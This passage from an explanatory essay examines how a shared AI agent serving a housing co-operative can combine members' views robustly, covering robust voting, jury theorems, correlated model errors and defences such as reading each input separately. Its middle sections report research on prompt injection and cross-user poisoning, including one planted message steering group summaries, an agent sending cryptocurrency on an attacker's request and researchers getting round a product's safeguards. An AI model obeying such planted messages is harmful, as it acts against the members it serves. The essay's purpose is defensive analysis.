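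Honest members face the same limit. If all 31 score a repair at 10, the result is only 3.1. For the full group to reach 10, L must be at least 0.32, and ten malicious members could then shift a score by 3.2. An ordinary mean of scores between 0 and 10 would give each member about as much influence when all 31 score an option, but if only one member scored it, that member would set the mean alone.

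The co-operative could use this median for its budget by replacing zero with last year's figure. With L set at £500, ten malicious members could move the budget by at most £5,000. But all 31 members together could move it by only £15,500, which may not be enough in a year when the roof fails.

### How Mehestan works

Members also use scores differently, and their scores are hard to compare when they rate different options. Suppose Bill scores the roof 10, the boiler 8, the gutters 5 and a new bench 0. Ann has the same views but scores only the roof, boiler and gutters. The paper's full algorithm, Mehestan, puts members' scores on a common scale before combining them.

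1. Mehestan stretches each member's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Bill's become 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and Ann's become 1, 0.6 and 0. It now looks as though Ann sees no value in repairing the gutters.
2. It compares the gaps between options that both members scored. Bill's gaps are half the size of Ann's, which suggests halving Ann's scores. The algorithm makes the same comparison with every other member who shares at least two differently scored options with Ann, and combines the suggestions using a robust mean.
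3. It compares the levels of the rescaled scores. After halving, Ann's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, each of which is 0.5 below Bill's, so this comparison suggests adding 0.5. A robust mean again combines the suggestions from different members.
4. It applies both corrections to each member's scores and combines the scores for each option with the regularised median.

The robust mean limits how far any suggestion can be from a central value. This limit grows with the number of suggestions, so with enough members the result is the ordinary mean. Each time Mehestan combines values, it uses a limit of L/7, which keeps one member's total effect on any final score below L.

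If all members have the same underlying preferences, Mehestan can recover them even though each member scores only some of the options. This guarantee requires every two members to share at least two options that both scored differently. More than N₀ members must also score each option, where

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)².

The gaps are the differences in value between options, leaving out ties. With L = 0.1, N₀ is at least 80, which is more members than the co-operative has. In Ann and Bill's example, the largest gap is 10 and the smallest is 2, so N₀ is 2,000. A smaller L gives better protection but requires more participants.

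Mehestan worked with far fewer scores in simulations. The researchers gave 150 honest voters the same underlying preferences over 300 options but different scoring scales, then measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true preferences. When all voters were honest and scored enough options, Mehestan recovered the preferences well, and setting L to 0.1 reduced its accuracy only slightly. When voters scored very few, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that stretches each voter's scores and takes medians, probably because too few voters had scored the same options.

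In the test with malicious voters, each honest voter scored about 8% of the options, so each option had only about twelve honest scores on average. Each malicious voter scored every option, about twelve times as many as an honest voter. Mehestan with L = 0.1 tolerated malicious voters better than a version with no limit. But the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, and a more realistic attack would have tried to promote or demote a particular option.

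The limit on each member's influence holds even if honest members disagree, but the guarantee of accuracy applies only when they all have the same preferences. *Robust Sparse Voting* conjectures that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can be guaranteed to recover preferences that only a majority of members share.

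## How can one message outweigh a majority, and does reading members separately prevent it?

All the limits so far assume that the combining rule is fixed before the reports arrive. A malicious member can report any figure, but no figure can turn the median into a mean or make the agent ignore the other thirty members, because ordinary code keeps the rule separate from the reports.

A language model doesn't reliably separate its instructions from the members' messages, because it receives both as one stretch of text and uses all of it to work out what to do next. If the co-operative's agent pastes 31 messages about the roof into one prompt and asks what the group wants, any of those messages can affect how the model treats the others. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text that the model should only read ends up directing what it does.

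A good model resists most such attempts. But the method doesn't limit how much one message can affect the result, so the agent is not guaranteed to withstand even one malicious member, whether or not the other thirty all agree.

### One planted opinion

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Zambrano and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single message changes a group statement. The researchers used questions from a 2023 British experiment, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, on which three to six people had each written an opinion. A model wrote a statement summarizing the group's view. The researchers then replaced one opinion with a text designed to steer the model, generated the statement again, and checked whether its stance (agree, disagree or ambiguous) had changed. They tested seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano.

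Texts supporting the proposal turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into agreement. Texts against it turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive ones into disagreement. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or invented statistics, which suggests that the models mostly followed the text as an instruction rather than evaluating it as an argument.

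These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because in a group of four split two against two, replacing an opponent with a supporter would change an honest count too.

In the tests of defences, Llama's statement changed in 57.9% of cases when there was no defence. A detector deleted more than 99% of the planted texts and none of the genuine opinions, but the rate fell only to 47.7%, so most of the remaining errors must have come from a second problem, the model's failure to follow the majority. Reducing each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons lowered the rate to 41.6%. Training the model to write out a tally before the statement lowered it to 20.2%, compared with 29.6% for an untrained model with a calculator. Code can count five stances without errors, so it's odd to use a language model for it.

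### Cross-user poisoning

A group statement is a single decision, but the co-operative's agent also handles requests all month and stores them in memory. This allows cross-user poisoning, where one member's message changes what the agent later does for other members.

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 111 tasks from existing tests of single-user agents, covering airline bookings, office work and Slack, and divided each task among several users. GPT-4.1 mini played the honest users, who saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent saw everything. The attacker was one more user, who could send ordinary messages but couldn't edit the history. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action while serving somebody else.

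| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With a filter on incoming messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads, succeeded against the same models only 0% to 4% of the time. On the Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 1% of the hidden instructions but 98% of the attacker's messages.

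Developers have trained models to distrust instructions in documents. But group members are supposed to give instructions, so a filter that flagged every instruction would also block legitimate ones, such as Ann's request for a plumber. The weakest model was the safest, probably because it is worse at following anyone's instructions.

The comparison is a little unfair because the document attacks used standard wording from 2024 that developers had had time to train against. Training against cross-user poisoning might also narrow the gap, but the model would have to learn which requests should apply to everybody, and that depends on the group.

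The attacks also kept working after the attacker stopped writing. When Patlan and colleagues ran one attack alongside five honest tasks, it affected at least one task in about 59% of the Slack runs, 61% of the airline runs and 86% of the office runs. In most of those affected runs, it affected four or five of the five tasks. A malicious voter gets only one vote on each decision, but one message to an agent could affect many later decisions, such as how it pays invoices two months later.

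The researchers also attacked two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, on a private server with their own accounts. Continua had safeguards to stop one user's requests from carrying over to others, but the researchers got around them. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another user's account. They point out that the same thing can happen without malice, when the agent keeps applying one user's request to everybody. For example, if one member asks for reminders at six in the morning, the agent may send them to everyone in the building.

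### What newer models change

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 are now several generations old, so their percentages don't describe current agents. More recent tests show that ordinary prompt injection now rarely succeeds, but it still works sometimes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

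Those are rates per attempt, and a member can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, ten attempts would have a 59% chance. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their attackers had an unusual advantage because they could read the agent's whole conversation before writing, but members of a shared channel can often read it too.

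The competition tested attacks through documents and web pages within a single turn. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), which comes closer to the situation of a shared agent, the attacker plants content in the agent's session, memory or reusable skills, and a later, unrelated request sets it off. State-of-the-art agents remained vulnerable even when they resisted attacks within a single interaction, and reusable skills were the weakest point.

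Most security tests wouldn't detect this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A good score on a standard injection test is therefore weak evidence that a shared agent is safe.

### Keeping tasks apart

One remedy is to put each participant's text in a separate prompt. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single model call read two robots' observations and chose both robots' actions. When the researchers planted an instruction in the first robot's observations, the second robot also misbehaved in all five runs, even though its own observations contained no planted text. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, where a poisoned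 message early in the shared chat history reaches every participant.

Patlan and colleagues used a small model to sort incoming messages into task groups, and the agent read only the history of the task group it was serving. No attack succeeded in any of the three settings. GPT-4.1 completed slightly more honest tasks than before in the office setting, but its success rate fell from 47% to 44% in the airline setting and from 81% to 67% in Slack. The researchers attribute the losses to sorting errors, which can hide messages the agent needs.

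The perfect score is less impressive because the attackers had no part in the honest users' tasks, so sorting the messages correctly was enough to keep them out. Patlan and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no protection against an attacker who belongs to the same task group. It could keep an argument about the garden from affecting the boiler repair, but it would not protect the decision about the roof, because all 31 members belong to the group making it.

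The agent's memory needs the same separation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with simulated users in which an agent disclosed one user's entries to another because it searched a common store. Either splitting the store by user or checking who owned each entry prevented this. The survey also covers a study in which agents with no memory feature passed on harmful goals through shared files, so separation has to cover everything the agent can write to and later read.

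### Permissions for each member

Harness-MU, the system that enforces each user's permissions with fixed code around the model, also keeps members' histories separate. The model call that answers a member reads that member's history and the shared context, but not the other members' histories.

Separation alone wasn't enough to protect secrets. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek's separate replies leaked something in 6.8% of cases before the final scan. The scan caught all of these leaks without blocking any reply to an authorised user. However, the scan and the privacy score check for the same listed pieces of text, so the scan removes exactly what the score would have counted. Both would miss a salary disclosed in words that weren't on the list.

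Harness-MU also helped models choose between instructions. The accuracy of the OpenAI model in the test rose from 31% to 78% when requests conflicted, and from 42% to 91% when they didn't. Harness-MU lets the model retry replies that fail the test's own checks, but those retries accounted for only about 8 of the 49 points gained in the tests without conflicts.

Permissions work well for actions that only some members may order. If Bill has no authority over payments, he can't move money, because code outside the model blocks the payment regardless of what he writes. Permissions help much less with the decision about the roof, since every member is entitled to a say and a permission doesn't limit how much each member's message influences the model.

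A malicious member can also still attack through the shared context. In the set-up that Yang and colleagues used for Muses-Bench, each member has a private session, and after every turn the agent decides what to copy into the context that others can see. Anything a malicious member gets copied there reaches every other member's model call.

### Reading separately, then counting

For decisions that belong to everybody, the main defense is to isolate and then aggregate, which means that the model gives a short answer to each input separately and a fixed rule combines the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) developed this method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using passages that a system has retrieved, often from the web. A malicious web page among ten search results is in much the same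 position as a malicious member of a group.

Their system, RobustRAG, works as follows:

1. Divide the passages into groups that don't overlap. By default, each passage is its own group.
2. Ask the model the question once for each group, showing it only that group's passages. It may answer "I don't know".
3. Extract the keywords from each answer with ordinary code, and count how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't add to the count.
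4. Discard keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. Give the model the question and the remaining keywords in alphabetical order, and ask for a final answer. It doesn't see the passages again.

A malicious passage can still take complete control of the model in step 2, but only for one answer, so it can add at most one to the count of any keyword. In the co-operative, a message telling the model to ignore all other members would have no effect on how it reads their messages, because it reads each one separately. Members could still have persuaded one another before writing.

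RobustRAG uses keywords because people phrase the same answer differently. A simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. When the options are fixed, RobustRAG takes a majority vote instead.

The protection depends heavily on the threshold in step 4. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues keep a keyword if it appears in at least three answers or 20% of them, whichever is lower, not counting answers of "I don't know". Two malicious passages are therefore enough to get any keyword kept when there are ten answers, and three are enough when there are 31 members. The right answer would probably be kept too, but the model would have to choose between the two without seeing how many answers supported each.

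To protect the list against fifteen malicious members, the co-operative would have to raise the threshold to sixteen, and the list might then often be empty.

#### The certificate

In addition to running experiments, Xiang and colleagues calculate, for each test question, whether any attack of a given size could produce a wrong answer. They need the calculation because an experiment can show only that a defence withstood the attacks somebody tried.

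With fixed options, the program only checks that the leading option's margin among the honest answers is larger than the number of malicious passages, as in any majority vote. With keywords, the program finds every word whose inclusion the attacker could control. It runs the final step with each combination of those words and certifies the question only if every run gives the right answer. If there are more than about fifteen such words, it stops and counts the question as a failure.

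The calculation requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so it is a way to test the method in advance. An agent can't use it during a live decision because it doesn't know which members are honest.

The main tests used ten passages, one of them malicious. With the small model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of short questions about recent events without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It certified 38% of the questions, compared with none for ordinary RAG. On a multiple-choice version, it certified 71%.

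RobustRAG was much more accurate under real attacks than its certificate guarantees. Under prompt injection, ordinary RAG's accuracy on the short questions fell to 5%, while RobustRAG with keywords got 72% right. The certified 38% is a lower bound on accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the system, and the attacks in the experiment were weaker than this worst case.

The models in these tests are old, but that matters less here than for MURMUR, because the guarantee already assumes that a malicious passage controls the model whenever the model reads it. A better model would mainly give more accurate answers from the honest passages, which should raise the share of questions the method can certify. Reading the passages separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as reading them together.

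Keywords lose too much when the answer is a paragraph, so Xiang and colleagues combine the readings of longer texts one word at a time. The model predicts the next word from each passage separately, and code adds up the probabilities. No passage can add more than 1 to any word's total. If the leading word isn't far enough ahead, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without reading any passages.

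### How many members to read at once

The agent could read several members' messages together, which gives the model more to work with. But one malicious member could then control the answer for that whole group. In the worst case, every malicious member is in a different group, so the agent needs a majority of groups that contain no malicious members at all. If it divides n members into groups of g, there are ⌈n/g⌉ groups, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the agent can withstand

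f = (⌈n/g⌉ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

| Members read together | Number of groups | Malicious members that 31 can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 0 |

The last group is smaller when the numbers don't divide evenly. Both the table and the ordinary majority limit of fifteen assume a yes/no question on which all the honest answers agree.

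Assigning members to groups at random helps only a little. With groups of three, six malicious members have a 29% chance of landing in six different groups, which would give them a majority of the eleven groups. Ten malicious members have a 98% chance of reaching at least six groups. An agent that read every member separately would have withstood all ten.

Xiang and colleagues observed the same trade-off. In one of their tests, reading passages separately lowered accuracy by seven percentage points when there was no attack. Reading them in groups of three recovered all seven points but reduced the share of questions that the method could certify.

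Overlapping groups are slightly more tolerant. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) requires more than half of all possible combinations of a given number of passages to be free of malicious passages. Under that condition, 31 members could include up to eight malicious ones with combinations of two, six with combinations of three, and three with combinations of five.

Tan and colleagues' method converts each combination into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks a combination from the middle of the most tightly clustered majority. With 20% of the passages poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. It makes far fewer model calls than RobustRAG, but it was designed mainly to resist false information, not prompt injection.

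### What separate reading gives up

An agent that reads members separately can't combine what different members know. Suppose Ann notices that the cheapest roofing quote leaves out the scaffolding. Bill, a retired builder, knows that scaffolding for the building costs about £9,000. Carol has a second quote that is £5,000 higher and includes scaffolding. A model that read all three messages together would conclude that Carol's quote is cheaper overall. No single message contains that conclusion, so the agent can't reach it by counting separate answers, whatever counting method it uses.

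Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from a single passage. For harder ones, they suggest splitting the question into simpler parts and running the method on each. For example, the agent could ask whether the cheapest quote includes scaffolding. But thirty members don't know, so Ann's correct answer would be the only one, and any safe threshold would exclude it. The agent would do better to treat her message as a reason to read the quote itself.

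*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the lost reasoning. It also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and code picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. The main model then reads those documents together.

This worked better than RobustRAG's keywords, especially for longer answers. With GPT-4o mini and no attack, it scored 76% on questions about recent events, compared with 71% for RobustRAG, and 80 out of 100 on short biographies, compared with 61. When the researchers planted an attack in one of the ten documents, it scored 70% or 76% on the questions, depending on where that document ranked in the search results.

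The guarantee is weaker, though. If the contradiction checker never makes mistakes, the method picks out exactly the honest documents as long as they are a majority. If it sometimes errs, the proof holds only when at most one fifth of the documents are malicious, there are many documents, and the errors are rare enough. When two sets are equally large, the method favors documents that rank higher in the search results, but a co-operative of equals has no such ranking. Finding the largest set by trying every subset is also slow for 31 members, because there are about two billion subsets. A faster version of the method works on random samples.

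The final step also brings back the original problem, because the model again reads several people's text together. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack has to push the answer away from the honest ones to do any harm, so the checker should detect it. That is reasonable for a search engine that answers one question and retains nothing afterward, but a shared agent also handles other matters. A member could send a message that agrees with everybody about the roof but is meant to affect next month's payments, and the checker would find no contradiction.

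The same risk arises whenever members' wording reaches a later prompt. Gudiño and colleagues warn that an attack might get through their summaries of each person's reasons. The co-operative's agent might count the votes correctly but quote some of the members' comments in the minutes. If it read those minutes before the next meeting, the comments would be back in a prompt that affects everybody. It is much safer to pass on only values that code can check, such as yes or no, a contractor's number or an amount in pounds.

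### Fixed ballots and free text

A fixed ballot avoids these problems because members tick a box and code counts the ticks, so a malicious member can only cast a vote. The limit of fifteen then holds without any assumptions about a language model.

Reading each member's free text separately and reducing it to yes or no comes close to a direct vote, but the model may misread honest members. Suppose that in a group of 31, all the honest members want the repair, all the malicious members oppose it, and the model mistakes 5% of the honest messages for a no. With fifteen malicious members, the model must read all sixteen honest messages correctly to get the right result, and the chance of that is 44%. With thirteen, it can misread two honest messages, and the chance rises to 94%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a model may well misread the same phrase every time. The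 agent can largely fix misreadings by showing each member the vote it recorded and letting them correct it.

A ballot covers only the options somebody thought of, so a member who wants to patch the roof now and replace it in three years may find no box to tick. As with the garden proposals, a model can draft the options from everybody's messages and leave the decision to a fixed ballot, as long as members can add options the model left out.

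Voting doesn't help with everyday requests, such as asking the plumber to come on Thursday, because only one member is asking. For those, the co-operative has to rely on permissions and on keeping members' histories separate. A form is safer than a message here too. If a payment request consists of an amount and a firm chosen from the approved list, the code that makes the payment never has to interpret free text.

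## How many malicious voters does it take when honest members are fallible and share sources?

A fixed ballot limits a malicious member to one vote, but honest members can still be wrong. Suppose the co-operative votes on whether the roof will last another winter. There is a right answer, but nobody will know it until spring. If the agent could check answers itself, it would be enough for one honest member to give the right one. Since it can't, it has to count votes, including some mistaken ones from honest members.

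### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right about a question like this. His jury theorem covers a vote between two options, one of them right, and makes two assumptions:

- **Competence:** each member votes for the right option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** given the right answer, one member's vote carries no information about another's.

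The chance that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 31 members is right 87% of the time, and a majority of 301 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Suppose f of the n members are malicious and always vote for the wrong option. The calculation is the same as when a share p of the honest members want yes, except that p is now how often an honest member is right. In a large group, the malicious fraction must stay below 1 − 1/(2p) for the right option to win. This limit is 17% if honest members are right 60% of the time, 33% at 75% and 44% at 90%.

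*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extends the theorem to voters of unequal competence, provided their average competence exceeds one half. A malicious member who always votes wrong has a competence of zero, and including such members in the average gives the same limit.

On average, an honest member who votes correctly with probability p adds 2p − 1 votes to the right option's lead, and a malicious member takes away one. When p is 60%, each malicious member therefore cancels out five honest ones. In a group of 31, five malicious members cancel out 25 of the 26 honest ones, so the vote is little better than a coin toss.

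| Malicious members of 31 | Vote is right if p = 60% | If p = 75% | If p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 52% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 99% |
| 13 | 1% | 14% | 73% |

Five of 31 is 16%, just within the 17% limit. But the limit is only the point where a very large group stops being right more often than wrong, so a group that wants a reliable answer has to stay well below it. With 500 malicious members among 3,100, also 16%, the vote would still be right only about 65% of the time. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the fraction an adversary must control "has no single answer", because it depends on how clear the question is and how many people vote.

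Replacing majority voting with another rule won't help against an attacker who can pick which votes to corrupt. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) shows that, among balanced rules for two options, majority voting best resists an attacker who can change a fixed number of votes after everyone has voted.

The calculation assumes that malicious members know the right answer. A malicious member who is right 60% of the time and votes against their own opinion will vote correctly 40% of the time. If all the malicious members did this independently, the limit would go back up to one half. But they can confer and all vote against whichever answer most of them believe, so a cautious designer should assume that they always vote wrong.

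### When honest members make the same mistakes

Independence is the less realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Members of a housing co-operative talk to each other, read the same surveyor's report and remember the same leak, so if one of them is wrong about the roof, others probably are too.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if members are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the share of right votes vary more from one question to the next. If every pair of members has the same correlation, that share varies as much as it would in a group of

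n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to count a panel's effective votes. With ρ = 0.2, the co-operative's 31 members count as about 4.4 independent voters. Recruiting 279 more would raise this only to 4.9, and no group could exceed 1/ρ, or five.

Each malicious member still has only one vote out of 31, so this doesn't mean that five of them could outvote the 4.4. The honest members still cast the same number of right votes on average, but it happens more often that many of them are wrong at once. The next table shows the effect when honest members are right 75% of the time. It uses a beta-binomial model, in which some questions are harder than others for everybody.

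| Malicious members of 31 | Vote is right with independent errors | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 82% |
| 5 | 96% | 78% |
| 10 | 57% | 60% |

With no malicious members, the vote now fails about one time in seven instead of one time in 770. If errors were independent, it would take seven or eight malicious members to make the vote fail that often. Correlation slightly helps the group once there are ten malicious members, because the honest members then need a lopsided vote to win, and correlated votes are lopsided more often.

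### One source that everybody trusts

A larger group can still overcome some kinds of correlation. In 1992, Ladha studied how free speech can keep the correlation between votes low, and most models of that period kept Condorcet's conclusion as long as votes weren't too correlated. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) showed that shared evidence limits a group's accuracy no matter how many people vote.

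In their model, the truth affects the votes only through evidence that all the jurors share. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret this evidence as an ideal observer would, and jurors make mistakes independently. The majority of a large jury will therefore almost certainly reach the ideal interpretation. But the evidence can be misleading. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, for example, even an ideal observer might conclude that the person was guilty, and adding jurors would not correct that mistake.

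The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If everyone in the co-operative relies on one surveyor's report, and such reports are right 90% of the time, honest voters can't be right more often than that, however many there are. In their 2004 version, Dietrich and List add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much certainty that standard requires.

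Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, under which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones.

A shared source also gives an attacker an alternative to recruiting members. Suppose the surveyor's report correctly says that the roof won't last, and each honest member interprets it correctly 90% of the time. An attacker who recruits thirteen of the 31 members still loses 73% of the time. Swapping the report for a forgery that says the roof will last would almost always succeed without any recruits, because the honest members would interpret the forgery just as accurately.

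The source only has to reach some of the honest members. With three malicious members, the attacker needs thirteen more wrong votes for a majority of sixteen. If thirteen honest members believe a false post in a residents' chat, the attacker wins even if the other fifteen vote correctly.

### What the Byzantine limits assume

The Byzantine limits still hold when members' errors are correlated, because the proofs already allow malicious members to share everything they know and coordinate every message. The proofs require only that the total number of failures stays within f. If honest members can be wrong about the facts, the designer has to count the mistaken ones towards f too, because the agent can't tell a vote based on a forged report from a malicious one.

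Correlation between members' errors affects how likely it is that more than f of them will fail. Suppose all 31 members are honest and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, more than fifteen will be wrong less than once in 100 million votes. If they all follow one source that is wrong 10% of the time, all 31 will be wrong in one vote out of ten. The average number of members who are wrong is about three in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss the risk of them all failing together.

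### Whether members should see one another's answers

Members can also become less independent by learning what others think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 participants in Zurich, who worked in groups of twelve. They answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everybody's answers. They earned money for accuracy, so nobody had a reason to conform or to mislead the others.

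Seeing other people's answers made participants' estimates much more alike and made participants more confident, but the group hardly became more accurate. Someone who asked such a group for advice would therefore see more agreement without getting a better answer.

The participants shared a bias even before they saw each other's answers. Their median first estimate was too low on all six questions, and less than half the true figure on three of them. Using the median protects a group from a few extreme reports, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

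Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, disputes the conclusion that influence harms a group. The squared error of a group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. If the estimates become more alike and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it had. Becker also argues that the groups were too small for the experiment to detect an improvement in the group's answer.

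Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people, first published in 2017. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice. Some worked alone and others in networks of 40, where they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the group's median fell by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. The group's estimate did not improve significantly when people revised their answers alone.

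The groups improved because accurate people changed their estimates less than inaccurate people, so they had more influence on the group's final estimate. This works only if the people who hold firm tend to be right. A malicious member can also hold firm, and would gain influence the same way, as members of a committed minority do.

In centralised networks, where one person had many more connections than the others, the group followed that person. The error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. An attacker would therefore benefit from taking over the central position. In the co-operative, the agent may occupy that position if it tells each member its own answer before they vote.

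In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether centralised or decentralised influence works better depends on the group's first estimates. Decentralised influence worked better when those estimates resembled a bell curve. When a few estimates were far too high, centralised influence worked better, because it kept those few from dominating the group's average. But their model gives everyone the same chance of being the central person, whereas an attacker would try to take that position.

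None of these experiments included anyone trying to mislead the group. For a co-operative that suspects some of its members, it is safer to collect everyone's first vote before showing anyone the results. The agent can still hold a discussion and a second vote afterwards, and compare the two votes to see who changed their mind.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Members increasingly get their facts from AI assistants. If sixteen of the 31 ask the same assistant whether the roof will last and vote as it suggests, its answer determines the result, even if nobody is malicious.

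Using different assistants helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

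Kohli measured how correlated errors affect a vote among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

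The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. But the same panel also counted as only two independent voters on another test, where it was right 93% of the time, so the correlation doesn't seem to come from weak models struggling with ambiguous sentences. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters. The comparison favours humans somewhat, because human votes defined the right answers. Still, if each of the 31 co-operative members asked a different model, and the models' errors had the same 0.39 correlation, the members would count as only 2.4 independent voters.

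The same pattern appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but majority voting couldn't identify which one.

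Two models can also share many errors when the correlation between them is low. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each wrongly accepts a fraction e of false claims, both accept

e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 20%, the chance that two members both err is 4% if their errors are independent, 8.2% if ρ = 0.26, and 9.8% if ρ = 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations for models from different families (0.26) and from the same family (0.36), using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Choosing more accurate models would therefore reduce shared errors more reliably than choosing models from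 different companies.

### What this means for replicated agents

An agent that runs as several copies faces the same problem. If the copies run the same model, one misleading document may fool all of them. Copies still protect against failures that affect one machine at a time, such as a crash or a break-in.

Running a different model in each copy helps only partly. A majority vote of nine copies can withstand four wrong answers, but all nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

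Unanimous answers are therefore weaker evidence than they look. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much disagreement to expect if errors are independent. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two advisers disagree with it about 61% of the time. If such a panel almost never disagrees, either the questions are easy or the advisers make the same errors.

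The agent can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example "the roof will last the winter" and "the roof won't last the winter". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as both models being right.

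A better remedy is to get more independent evidence. Suppose the co-operative commissions three surveys, each right 90% of the time, from surveyors who don't see one another's reports. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least two are right. An attacker would then have to corrupt two reports instead of one.

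## How small a committed minority can turn a group?

A malicious member can mislead many honest members at once with a forged survey, but can also win them over one at a time by talking to them. The counting limits are calculated with f, the number of malicious members, fixed throughout a decision, so they leave out this one-at-a-time persuasion. A member who sincerely changes their mind is still honest, but their vote now counts for the malicious side.

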